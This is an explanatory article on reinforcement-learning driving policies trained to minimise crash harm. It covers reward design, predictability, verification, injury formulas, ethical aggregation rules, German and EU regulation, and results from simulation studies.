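# Can a driving policy trained to minimise harm be predicted and verified?

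## What is a driving policy trained to minimise harm?

A driving policy is the function that turns what a car senses into steering, braking and throttle. Engineers can write one as a list of rules or train a neural network. A harm-minimising policy is a neural network trained mainly to minimise a hand-written score for the injury or damage that a collision causes. The method comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves a numerical score by trial and error. Most published examples are small simulation studies. Commercial robotaxis are not publicly known to use a harm score, so their safety records can't be taken as evidence about harm-minimising policies.

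### One emergency, step by step

A car travelling at 60 km/h comes up behind another doing 40. When the gap is down to 10 metres, the driver in front brakes hard. If the following car does nothing, it hits the other in about a second. If it brakes fully a tenth of a second after the car in front does, and both slow at 8 m/s², it still hits the other car at around 16 km/h. Swerving into the next lane avoids the collision, unless something is already there.

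Merola, Falchi and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Damage Minimization in Critical Events for Self-driving Vehicles*, trained a network for emergencies of this type, and its simple design illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the information the policy receives about the current situation. Here it is the four latest images from one camera above the windscreen, because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. An *action* is something the policy can do next. This policy can brake, coast or accelerate while steering left, straight or right, and it picks one of these nine combinations ten times per simulated second.

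After each action, the *reward function* returns a number. Merola and colleagues subtract between 1 and 100 points for a collision, depending on the force of the impact. This penalty is the harm function. They add smaller terms for distance covered, speed and following the road. These terms are *reward shaping*, extra reward for behaviour that the designers think will help learning. Without it, the network would get very little feedback, since collisions become rare as the driving improves. Control engineers equivalently minimise a *cost function*, which is the reward function with its sign flipped.

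One run through an emergency is an *episode*, in this case sixty steps, or six seconds. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much future harm counts in training. Merola and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a crash worth −100 that happens thirty steps (three seconds) later counts as about −74 now. With γ at 0.9, the same crash would count as about −4, and training would put almost no weight on avoiding it early.

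Training adjusts the policy to raise its *expected* return, the average over all the episodes it might meet. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that this average ranks every possible policy against every other, and that a different reward formula generally gives a different ranking. In an invented example, braking always ends in a bump from the car behind, which scores −20, while swerving scores 0 if the next lane is empty and −100 if it is not. If a car is in that lane one time in ten, swerving averages −10 and has the higher expected return. If a car is there more than one time in five, braking does. A policy that can see the other lane can choose case by case. But a single camera above the windscreen will often miss a car alongside the rear door, and then the policy has to choose based on how likely a car is to be there.

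### How the network learns

The network of Merola and colleagues does not output an action directly. It outputs nine estimates, one per action, of the return that would follow if the car took that action now and the best ones afterwards. The policy consists in taking the action with the highest estimate. At the start the estimates are worthless, and the training loop improves them:

1. The simulator sets up an emergency, and the network receives the camera images and produces its nine estimates.
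2. The program takes the action with the highest estimate or, with a small probability, a random one, so that it also tries manoeuvres that currently look bad.
3. The simulator moves forward by a tenth of a second and returns a reward and a new image.
4. The program stores this experience and draws a batch of old experiences from memory. For each it compares the network's estimate with a better-informed one: the reward that actually came, plus γ times the highest estimate for the situation that followed.
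5. It adjusts the network's weights slightly to shrink the squared difference between the two, and goes round again.

The comparison in step 4 spreads the effect of a crash to the estimates for earlier moments. At first only the estimate for the last moment before impact drops. On later passes the estimate for the moment before that drops too, because that moment leads to a situation with a bad estimate. Eventually the network rates "carry on straight" badly a second or more before the collision, without any instruction to brake or swerve. Other algorithms adjust the policy more directly, but they use the same cycle of acting, scoring and adjusting.

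This is also why researchers train in a simulator. A policy that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) names exploration without damage to the car or other objects as the crucial challenge of learning on real roads. The difficulty is worse for a harm score than for most others, because the network needs experience of both glancing blows and full-speed impacts to learn that a glancing blow is better. But a network trained in a simulator learns everything it knows about harm from simulated tyres, brakes and collisions, and Merola and colleagues accept that moving such a system to a real car takes a further round of fine-tuning.

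### Whole driver or emergency specialist

A policy that does all the driving cannot be trained only to minimise harm, because it could do that by keeping the car parked. Its reward must also count progress, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for that progress. A policy that takes over only in emergencies avoids most of this trade-off, because it can almost ignore the journey for the six seconds it drives.

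Merola and colleagues built the second sort. They assume that another system handles ordinary driving, and they propose a separate network to recognise danger and switch between that system and the emergency policy. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a more elaborate switch, which assesses the risk of the ordinary driving policy's current behaviour and intervenes only when it detects an urgent threat. Emergency policies also differ in purpose. The one in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) is meant to avoid collisions at the limits of the car's grip. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) includes unavoidable crashes, where the policy can only make the injuries less severe.

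The emergency specialist is harder to check than its narrower range of situations would suggest. The switch is a new component that can activate too late, or activate when nothing is wrong and make the car swerve on an empty road. The specialist also has to start from whatever speed and position the ordinary driver has left it with.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

"Predictable" can refer to any of three properties of such a policy, and a network can have one without the others.

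*Repeatability* means that the same input always gives the same action. A trained network is repeatable if its weights no longer change and it always takes the action with the highest estimate. Some policies output probabilities and draw an action at random, so they are not repeatable unless engineers make them always take the most likely action. Repeatability helps with debugging because an engineer can replay a failure. It is less useful on the road, because a camera practically never records the same images twice.

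*Smoothness* means that a small change in the situation produces a small change in the action. The nine estimates change gradually as the picture changes, but the action can change abruptly because the policy picks the one with the largest estimate. If "brake" is at −12.0 and "steer left" is at −12.1, a slightly different shadow on the road can reverse their order, and the car steers left instead of braking.

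*Foreseeability* means that an engineer can say beforehand what the car will do. Anyone can do this for a written rule such as "brake fully if impact is less than 1.5 seconds away". A network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no one can tell which manoeuvre it will choose by reading them. In the design of Merola and colleagues, the first fully connected layer alone has about 800,000 weights. The practical way to find out what the network does in a given situation is to run it in that situation.

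Suppose an engineer runs the opening emergency with a gap of 10.0 metres, then 9.8 metres, and the car brakes both times. At 9.9 metres it swerves left, and it does so every time she repeats the run. The policy is perfectly repeatable but not smooth. She did not foresee the swerve, because any sensible person would have expected the car to brake at a gap between two at which it had braked.

*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a safe driving policy sometimes has to change its steering abruptly, which is a good reason for engineers not to insist on smoothness. Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of the road. A car to the left of centre should pass on the left, and a car to the right of centre should pass on the right. If the policy's steering changes gradually between those two cases, a car starting somewhere near the centre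 will steer neither way and hit the obstacle. The policy can avoid this by passing on the same side from every start, but some cars then take a much longer way round. If the possible starting states form a ring around the obstacle, and all of them must end in one goal region, the paper proves that no continuous policy is safe from every start. A better training algorithm does not help, because the problem comes from the shape of the free space.

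The written rule in the example above also jumps, at exactly 1.5 seconds, but this alarms nobody because everyone knows where the jump is. Of the three properties, foreseeability matters most for safety and is the hardest to get from a neural network.

### Two ways to go wrong

The *training distribution* is the range of situations the policy met in training and how often it met each. For Merola and colleagues, this was three kinds of emergency, equally likely, at five places in one simulated town, with both cars starting at between 30 and 60 km/h. One of these emergencies on a motorway at 110 km/h is *out of distribution*. The frequencies matter as much as the range. A policy might train where the next lane is occupied one time in ten, then drive in rush hour, where it is occupied one time in three. It has met every one of these situations in training, but by the figures given earlier it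 still makes the wrong choice.

A *specification failure* occurs when the reward scores a worse outcome above a better one. Suppose the designers want calm driving and subtract 30 points for every lane change. In the opening emergency, the bump loses 20 points and the clean swerve loses 30, so the policy with the best return hits the car in front. Training found that policy correctly, so the error is in the reward formula. Knox and colleagues criticise a published reward function for the same reason, because its penalty for lane changes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

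A *generalisation failure* occurs when the reward is right but the policy does something else in a new situation. Suppose the free lane was on the left in every training episode. "Swerve left" and "swerve into the free lane" would then earn identical returns, so the car could learn either. The first time the free lane is on the right, it may swerve competently into occupied space. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain that two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as its random starting weights. Shah and colleagues distinguish this from a network that breaks down on unfamiliar input, as a driving policy might in thick fog. They consider the competent kind of failure potentially much worse, because the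 policy still acts skilfully but towards the wrong goal.

Investigators can roughly tell the two failures apart after a crash by using the reward function to score both the crash and the manoeuvre the car should have made. If the crash scores higher, the reward function is at fault. If it scores lower, the reward function was fine and the policy failed to follow it, either because the situation was new or because training was incomplete even on familiar situations. The two faults need different remedies. Rewriting the reward function does not help a policy that has never seen a free lane on the right, and more varied training only makes a policy better at pursuing a bad reward function. A car can have both faults, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes of trained AI systems in general.

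### Testing, falsification and verification

*Testing* means running the policy on chosen or randomly drawn cases and counting the failures. An engineer might simulate a thousand emergencies with different gaps and speeds and find three collisions. If the cases come up as often as they would on the road, the count also estimates how likely a failure is. More tests without a failure raise confidence in the policy. However, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that proving the absence of failures this way could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples.

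*Falsification* is a search for a case in which a stated property fails. For the property "the car does not hit the vehicle in front", a search program varies when and how hard the lead car brakes, keeps the variations that produce the nearest misses, and varies those further. One collision refutes the property, but a search that finds none does not prove it.

*Verification* shows, by proof or bounded calculation, that a property holds for every case in a defined set. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the simplest form, in which an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and a solver determines whether any of those inputs can produce an unsafe output. If the car measures its distance to the vehicle ahead, the property might be that the network never selects the throttle for any gap between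 5 and 15 metres, with the speeds as in the opening emergency.

Testing at every half-metre misses the stray swerve at 9.9 metres, and a falsification search might or might not find it. An attempt to prove that "the car brakes at every gap from 9 to 11 metres" cannot succeed, because the statement is false, and an exact solver with enough time would return 9.9 as the counterexample. But a proof covers only the statement the engineer wrote down. A network could brake at every gap in the range and still brake too gently to stop in time, because the statement covers a decision at a single instant, which is only one of the many decisions that can lead to a collision.

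## How is the harm of a crash turned into one number?

Training can only favour one crash over another if each has a score. The designer of the harm function picks a measurable quantity to stand for injury, usually a speed, and a formula that turns it into points. The designer also decides whose injuries to count and how to weigh a passenger's injury against a cyclist's, so the score depends less on physics than a reader might think from the formulas.

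### Four harm functions

The simplest harm function is a fixed penalty, such as 100 points, for any collision. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) does the reverse in one part of its reward, adding a constant bonus for every episode that ends without a collision. A fixed penalty needs no injury data, and a policy that minimises it minimises the chance of a collision. But it doesn't account for severity. A nudge at walking pace gets the same penalty as a head-on crash at 100 km/h, so once a collision is certain, braking doesn't improve the policy's score.

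To tell the nudge from the head-on crash, the formula needs some measure of how violent the impact was. A common one is *delta-v* (Δv), the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash. If two vehicles collide and move on together, conservation of momentum gives

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × v

where m is mass and v is the closing speed, the speed at which the two approach each other. The lighter vehicle always has the larger delta-v. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate v from both vehicles' speeds and the angle α between their directions, as √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α). They then convert delta-v into a harm value between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve:

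H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The coefficients c₀ and c₁ set the position and steepness of the curve, and c_area adjusts for which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted them to US crash reports, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. H is roughly the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse.

This curve treats a broken thigh bone and a death alike, since both are past the threshold. Geisslinger and colleagues intend this, because they do not want to rule on whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. The curve also has no inputs for seat belts, rollovers or a second impact with a wall, and it flattens at high delta-v. With invented coefficients (c₀ = 6, c₁ = 0.5 per m/s, c_area = 0), reducing delta-v from 14 to 10 m/s cuts the harm from 0.73 to 0.27. Reducing it from 24 to 20 m/s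 cuts the harm by less than 0.02, so training a policy on this curve would do little to encourage braking in the worst crashes.

Energy-based scores start from the fact that kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. Wang and colleagues define the harm to vehicle 1 as

H₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × v²

and swap the masses for vehicle 2. If the vehicles stick together, this is twice the energy that the crash absorbs, divided by vehicle 1's own mass. The formula is easy to compute, but it contains no information about injuries. It has no threshold below which everyone walks away unhurt, it ignores the direction of the blow, and it suits two vehicles better than a vehicle and a pedestrian.

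All these formulas score a crash that has happened. A car choosing between manoeuvres also has to consider how likely each crash is, so Geisslinger and colleagues multiply the harm by the probability of the collision:

R = p × H

They call R the risk. For actions with several possible outcomes, de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, also multiply each outcome's probability by its harm, then add up the results. A reinforcement-learning policy needs no separate step for this multiplication, because training already works with the average return.

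A likely bump and an unlikely disaster can have the same expected harm. A 50% chance of harm 0.01 and a 1% chance of harm 0.5 both come to 0.005. The result also depends on how well the probability p is estimated. Geisslinger and colleagues derive p from a neural network's prediction of where other road users will go, but they don't account for detection errors, so a pedestrian the sensors miss adds no risk. For each road user, they keep only the highest risk at any moment of the manoeuvre, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. A car that spends ten seconds beside a lorry therefore scores no worse than one that passes it in two seconds, if the highest risk is the same.

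### The energy formula with numbers

As our own example, we applied the formula of Wang and colleagues to a collision between a 1,200 kg car and a 2,400 kg car at a closing speed of 10 m/s. The harm to the light car is 2,400/3,600 × 100 = 66.7, and the harm to the heavy car is 1,200/3,600 × 100 = 33.3, for a total of 100.

The two fractions add up to one, so the total is the closing speed squared, whatever the vehicles' masses. Two lorries of 20 tonnes each would also score 100 at 10 m/s, although their crash absorbs more than twelve times as much energy. Mass only affects how the formula divides the harm between the vehicles. Wang and colleagues leave the masses out of their training reward and multiply the squared closing speed by a weight for each collision. If the weights are equal, the policy learns from the same total with or without the masses.

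How the harm is divided between the two cars depends on the formula. Here the light car gets twice the harm of the heavy one. But the light car's delta-v is 6.7 m/s and the heavy car's is 3.3 m/s, so if injury grows with the square of delta-v, the light car's harm should be four times the heavy car's.

Two crashes at 7 m/s score 49 each, or 98 together, so a policy trained on this formula chooses them over the single crash at 10 m/s, which scores 100. That may be right, since people often escape serious injury in a collision at 25 km/h. But two crashes can also put twice as many people at risk. If harm rose in proportion to speed instead of its square, the two crashes would score 14 against 10, and the policy would choose the single crash. The exponent determines how many mild crashes are as bad as one severe crash. The middle car of three in an emergency stop faces this trade-off, because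 braking harder protects the car in front and endangers the one behind. Wang and colleagues designed their braking policy for that situation.

### Whose harm goes into the total

A harm function could count only the people in the car. Geisslinger and colleagues call a planner that does this "selfish" and note that passengers have an incentive to prefer it. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, give every road user a moral claim on how the car behaves. A pedestrian's claim is stronger if the impact would injure her more. But a passenger can reasonably expect some partiality from a car that acts on her behalf, and Evans and colleagues argue that people will not adopt cars that never show it. They treat being the passenger as one consideration among several and leave open how much it should weigh.

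Another choice is whether to count people or vehicles. The harm function of de Moura and colleagues leaves out the number of people in a vehicle, so a full bus counts the same as a car with only a driver. In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, Pickering and Burnham (2022) count people and value them all equally. In their scenario, the car must hit either a rigid barrier, which endangers its occupants, or a group of pedestrians.

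This choice requires comparing injuries to occupants with injuries to pedestrians. In one of Pickering and Burnham's examples, a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² with ten metres to go, so it hits whatever is in front of it at 17.3 m/s. For occupants, they estimate how deeply the front of the car will crumple and treat anything beyond its 59-centimetre crumple zone as high risk. For pedestrians, they use the impact speed. They then put both measures on a common scale of harm. Crash data can show how often people are hurt at each speed, although one of the pedestrian data sets they use has only 108 collisions. Matching a crumple depth to an impact speed also requires a judgement about which injuries are equally bad.

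De Moura and colleagues calculate a road user's harm by multiplying the change in its velocity by a single number, a vulnerability coefficient that should be higher for a pedestrian than for a person in a car. The speeds in their simulation were too low for the fatality statistics to show a difference, so they set the coefficient to one for everybody. With that setting, a pedestrian struck at 4 m/s counts as no worse off than a driver whose car changes speed by 4 m/s.

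### Adding up across people

The harm values for everyone involved in a crash can be combined in several ways. De Moura and colleagues compare three rules for doing this in a simulated emergency. Two pedestrians step into a road with barriers on both sides. The car moves into the opposite lane to avoid them, and another vehicle suddenly appears there. As long as at least one action avoids a collision, the car chooses its action using an ordinary driving reward. When no action does, it uses one of the three rules.

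The *utilitarian* rule picks the action with the smallest sum of expected harms. The car slows down and hits one pedestrian at 3.1 m/s.

The *contractarian* rule follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequality is acceptable only if it benefits the worst-off. It starts from the action with the most equal harms, measured by their standard deviation. It then makes the largest harm as small as possible without leaving anyone else worse off than under that starting action. Under this rule, the car hits a pedestrian at 4 m/s.

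The *egalitarian* rule also adds up the harms, but it first multiplies each person's harm by its squared distance from the average. The car speeds up and hits a pedestrian at 4.5 m/s. At the time of the choice, this action is predicted to hit both pedestrians, with a total expected harm of 10.8, while another action would hit only one, for a total of 5.8. The rule scores the other action as worse because one badly hurt pedestrian among three nearly unhurt road users is a very unequal result, and a second victim brings the harms closer together. This illustrates what philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality, which is that a situation can become more equal only because someone is worse off. De Moura and colleagues accept that this rule did worse than the other two and suggest that a different formula might help.

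The contractarian result depends heavily on the pedestrians' vulnerability coefficient, which the study set to one as a placeholder. The rule chose an action with expected harms of 4.4 and 4.0 for the two pedestrians over actions that would have spared them and hit the oncoming vehicle. If the coefficient were two, we calculate that the standard deviation for the chosen action would rise from 1.8 to 3.9. The most equal of the six actions that de Moura and colleagues list would then be a crash with the other vehicle, at 2.8, so the car would hit that vehicle instead of the pedestrians. This is one scenario at very low speeds, and de Moura and colleagues do not recommend any of the three rules.

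### Legal and ethical limits

Germany's ethical guidelines for automated driving rule out some ways of weighing people. The transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives in 2016 to write them. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out twenty rules. One prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The same rule forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, and bars people who take part in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing those who don't.

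The Commission still thinks that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, if this lowers the risk to every road user equally. Nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, so such a rule is in everyone's interest. The Commission compares the rule to compulsory vaccination, which protects everybody although it harms a few people. But it refuses to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. Its members could not agree on cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the car can only affect how many survive.

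A harm function that only adds up injuries does not capture these distinctions. Suppose hitting two people in the car's path scores 2 and swerving into one bystander on the pavement scores 1. The policy with the best return hits the bystander, which is the kind of sacrifice the Commission forbids. Increasing the penalty for hitting bystanders can prevent this in a given case, but with enough people in the road, swerving again gives the lower total.

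The Commission's rules are recommendations, but Germany made some of them law in 2021 by amending its Road Traffic Act. Section 1e requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, contains nearly the same ban. As adopted in 2022, it also forbids putting the lives of people outside the vehicle below the lives of those inside, which rules out the selfish planner. The car should still take road users' vulnerability into account. The regulation's provisions on emergencies do not address whether a car may hit one person to spare two.

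These limits can conflict with accuracy. According to Pickering and Burnham, how badly a collision injures a pedestrian depends mainly on the impact speed, the type of vehicle and the pedestrian's age. A harm function that included age would predict injuries better, but it would also steer the car away from a frail person and towards a robust one. Pickering and Burnham treat age as fixed, and Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately exclude age and gender. A designer can give cyclists as a group a steeper injury curve than car occupants, but cannot make the curve steeper for older cyclists.

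### Several principles in one score

Geisslinger and colleagues made the most detailed attempt covered here to combine several ethical principles into one score. Their planner uses a neural network to predict how other road users will move. It then generates many possible paths for the car, scores each one, follows the best for a single time step, and starts again. The planner is not a reinforcement-learning policy, but the same score could serve as a reward function.

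Before comparing paths, the planner sorts them into four levels of validity. One condition for the top level is that the path's risk stays below a *maximum acceptable risk*. The planner may exceed this limit only if no path stays below it. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed the limit. The limit can't be zero, or the car would stay parked. The planner compares valid paths by adding up scores for risk, comfort and progress. If no path is valid, it compares paths by risk alone.

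The risk cost combines four terms:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

(The printed equation has J_B in the last place, but the text describes J_R.) The weights w determine how much each principle counts.

- J_B, the *Bayes* term, is the average risk over all road users.
- J_E, the *equality* term, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M, the *maximin* term, is the largest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.
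- J_R, the *responsibility* term, reduces the weight of risks that people have brought on themselves, for instance by breaking traffic rules. It adds up each person's risk times a responsibility value between 0 and 1.

The first two terms can favour different paths. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 0.001 and a cyclist 0.007, and another gives each of them 0.005. The first path has a lower average risk, 0.004, but a difference of 0.006. With equal weights, the two terms add up to 0.010 for the first path and 0.005 for the second, so the planner would accept more total risk to share it equally.

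The maximin term is on a different scale because it leaves out the probability. A possible harm of 0.5 would far outweigh risks of a few thousandths, but raising it to the tenth power reduces it to about 0.001. The exponent therefore acts as another weight.

As printed, the formula for the responsibility term, J_R, does not match the principle behind it. Geisslinger and colleagues state that their choice of weight prevents the planner from ever trying to increase the risk to a responsible person. But J_B divides the sum of risks by the number of road users, and J_R does not. With two road users, one of whom has a responsibility value of 0.6, J_B adds 0.5 times that person's risk and J_R subtracts 0.6 times it, so a higher risk to that person lowers the combined cost of these two terms. Dividing J_R by the number of road users fixes this and is probably what they meant.

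Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with the selfish planner and one that ignores risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was about the same as under the selfish planner, but the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower. In the crashes that occurred, the equal-weight and selfish planners did similar harm to third parties, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They left the responsibility term out of the test because the other simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

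### Should there be one number at all?

The main argument for a single score is that driving always involves trade-offs between people's safety and other goods, whether or not anyone writes them down. Setting a speed limit, for example, already means accepting some deaths in exchange for shorter journeys. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that a stated risk limit lets the public debate how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility. A score also gives a computer something to optimise, and it applies the same standard in situations the designers never thought about.

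The main argument against combining harms into one number is that anything in a sum can be outweighed. De Moura and colleagues, who built their own method on harm scores, conclude that a car also needs rules, because some actions are morally unjustifiable even when they minimise harm. The German commission goes further, holding that nobody can program decisions between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. Engineers have three main alternatives to simply minimising expected harm.

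*Hard constraints* are limits that the policy may not cross while it optimises everything else. A designer might minimise journey time subject to a risk of at most one in a million per manoeuvre. Pickering and Burnham describe an earlier controller that treats obstacles as hard constraints, and comfort and traffic laws as costs. A constraint can't rank the options when all of them violate it, as in an unavoidable crash, so the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues has to fall back on a score. A constraint also doesn't reward being safer than the limit, so a policy that minimises journey time will tend to take as much risk as the limit allows. And if the limit applies to average risk over many drives, a policy can satisfy it while putting a few people at very high risk.

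*Ranked rules* put the objectives in order, and a lower one only matters when the options are equal on all the higher ones. The German commission ranks personal injury above damage to property in this way. Its report acknowledges that damage to property may also hurt people, for example if a road tanker spills its oil or a city loses power. The commission kept the rule because it is feasible and works in most cases. When risk is measured on a continuous scale, two manoeuvres almost never have exactly the same injury risk, so a difference of one in a billion would override every lower objective. Designers can treat small differences as ties, but choosing how small means trading injury risk against the lower objectives.

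*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a single number, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. It gives rare, severe harm more weight than an ordinary average does. For example, suppose two policies each face 100 emergencies. The first causes a harm of 5 every time, while the second causes no harm in 99 of them and a harm of 200 in the other. The second has the lower average, 2 against 5, but its worst five cases average 40, against 5 for the first. A designer who minimises CVaR at 5% therefore chooses the first.

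Averaging only the worst 5% of outcomes ignores the other 95%, where a policy can become worse without any penalty. The average is also hard to estimate, because a thousand simulated emergencies contain only fifty cases in the worst 5% and ten in the worst 1%. If the simulator never produces the rarest and most violent crashes, they will be missing from the average. The designer also still needs a harm function to decide which outcomes are the worst 5%.

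## What have harm-minimising policies done in experiments?

In simulation, policies trained with a harm function have usually crashed less often, or less severely, than the simple emergency braking that researchers compared them with. Most of these experiments tested the policy on the same few types of emergency it had trained on. They are good evidence that training can lower a harm score, but we can infer little from them about how the policy would drive in other situations.

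### Does it help to grade the crash?

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an early policy that could brake but not steer. It chose between no braking and weak, medium or strong braking as a pedestrian crossed an urban road. The reward penalised braking too early and hitting the pedestrian, with a larger penalty for collisions at higher speeds. Collisions became rare enough to make learning unstable, so the researchers kept mixing stored collisions into the training data. The policy never hit the pedestrian when the *time to collision*, the time until impact if neither changes speed, was at least 1.5 seconds. At 0.9 seconds it hit the pedestrian in 61% of cases.

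A car that can only brake will hit anything closer than its stopping distance. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (Porav and Newman) therefore uses a policy that can also steer. The policy was trained in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with collisions 0.25 to 1.5 seconds away. The simulator supplies a small image in which every pixel is already correctly labelled as pedestrian, vehicle, road and so on, rather than a raw camera image. One network compresses this image and the car's speed into 128 numbers, and another predicts the next set of 128. The policy receives both sets and can output any amount of steering and braking.

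Porav and Newman trained two versions. The first lost one point for every person involved in a collision. The second lost each person's estimated risk of a fatal injury. For a pedestrian hit at v km/h, this is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

so a pedestrian costs 0.08 points at 50 km/h and 0.89 at 100 km/h. For a car occupant it is (Δv/71)⁴, with delta-v in miles per hour. The table gives the average risk of severe injury to pedestrians in some of the tests, in per cent.

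| Time to collision, initial speed | Straight-line braking | Fixed penalty | Injury-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, 10 m/s | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 s, 20 m/s | 5.40 | 2.46 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 s, 30 m/s | 6.08 | 2.86 | 3.49 |
| 0.75 s, 20 m/s | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 s, 30 m/s | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| 1.0 s, 30 m/s | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both policies did better than braking in most test conditions, so much of the benefit probably came from being able to steer. Scaling the penalty with the severity of the crash helped further at 10 and 20 m/s. But at 30 m/s with half a second left, the fixed-penalty policy did better than the severity-based one on an injury measure it had never trained on.

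The case for grading the penalty by injury is stronger for people in cars. At 20 m/s, the fixed-penalty policy left them slightly worse off than straight-line braking did at three of the four times to collision. At 0.75 seconds before collision, for example, their risk was 0.75% under the fixed penalty, 0.60% under braking and 0.12% under the injury-based penalty. This fits the design of the rewards, because the fixed penalty depends only on the number of people involved, so the policy gets no reward for making an unavoidable crash less severe.

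The percentages look low for such dangerous situations. A car that brakes at 9.8 m/s² from 30 m/s is still moving at 89 km/h after 15 metres, and at that speed the formula gives a pedestrian about a 75% risk of death. So the averages must include many tests in which the car hit no pedestrian.

The tests used the same simulator and varied the same quantities as the training, and no other road user braked or swerved to avoid the car. Porav and Newman also compare their injury-based policy with the braking policy of Chae and colleagues. At 0.9 seconds, they report a pedestrian collision rate of 1.4% for their policy and 61% for the braking policy. But the two teams used different simulations and only one of the policies could steer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

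### Avoiding the second collision

A car that swerves to avoid one vehicle can end up in the path of another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem at a simulated intersection in *Unexpected Collision Avoidance Driving Strategy Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The policy's car sets off at a green light while another car runs the red light at 60 km/h. The other car either drives straight across from the left or right, or turns left across the junction. The policy takes control one second before the cars would collide. It receives 36 laser distance measurements around the car from each of the four latest time steps, and chooses a speed and a steering angle.

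The reward is zero unless the car crashes. After a crash it is minus the estimated injury score of the policy's own driver, so nobody else's injuries count:

score = exp(2.011 × 10⁻⁷ × ½MΔv² + α)

M is the car's mass, fixed at 1,500 kg, and α depends on which part of the car is hit. The formula is closer to a fixed collision penalty than it looks, because even the lightest touch scores e^α. Kim and colleagues do not give the unit of delta-v. If it is km/h, a crash with a delta-v of 60 km/h scores only 72% more than a touch. If it is metres per second, the same crash scores 4% more.

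Kim and colleagues trained a second policy that also received the position of a goal across the intersection and earned reward for getting closer to it. Both policies usually avoided the car that ran the light, but the injury-only policy often failed to avoid ordinary traffic coming from the side or behind, while the second policy drove on and left the intersection. Crashing into that traffic would also have lowered the injury-only policy's reward, so in principle its training already favoured moving on. The extra reward probably made this easier to learn because it gave feedback for every metre of progress, not only after a crash.

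Across 30 trials of each type of emergency, the policies' average injury score was 8.92% of the human drivers' and 6.25% of an automatic braking system's. Both comparisons gave the policies an advantage. The human drivers used a desk simulator and had no warning of the emergencies. The braking system braked only when something came within three metres of the front of the car, and other vehicles hit the car after it stopped. The tests used the same three types of emergency as the training, and both varied the lanes and surrounding traffic at random.

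### One camera, nine actions, three emergencies

Merola and colleagues gave their policy less help with perception, because its only input is raw images from one camera. A ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network already trained on many labelled photographs, converts each of the four latest images into a 7 × 7 grid of visual features. The network normally averages this grid into a single list, which is enough to recognise a car but loses most of the information about where it is. Merola and colleagues found that averaging hurt performance, so they used the unaveraged grids. The layers trained for driving then compress the four grids and convert them into the nine estimated returns.

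They trained this network, of a type called a *deep Q-network*, on three emergencies in CARLA:

- The car in front suddenly brakes, and the policy has to brake or change lane.
- A vehicle crosses an intersection without traffic lights at high speed.
- An oncoming vehicle loses control and enters the policy's lane.

The collision penalty of 1 to 100 dominates the reward. Speed errors, such as accelerating when already driving too fast, have a weight of 5, and distance covered and steering errors each have a weight of 1.

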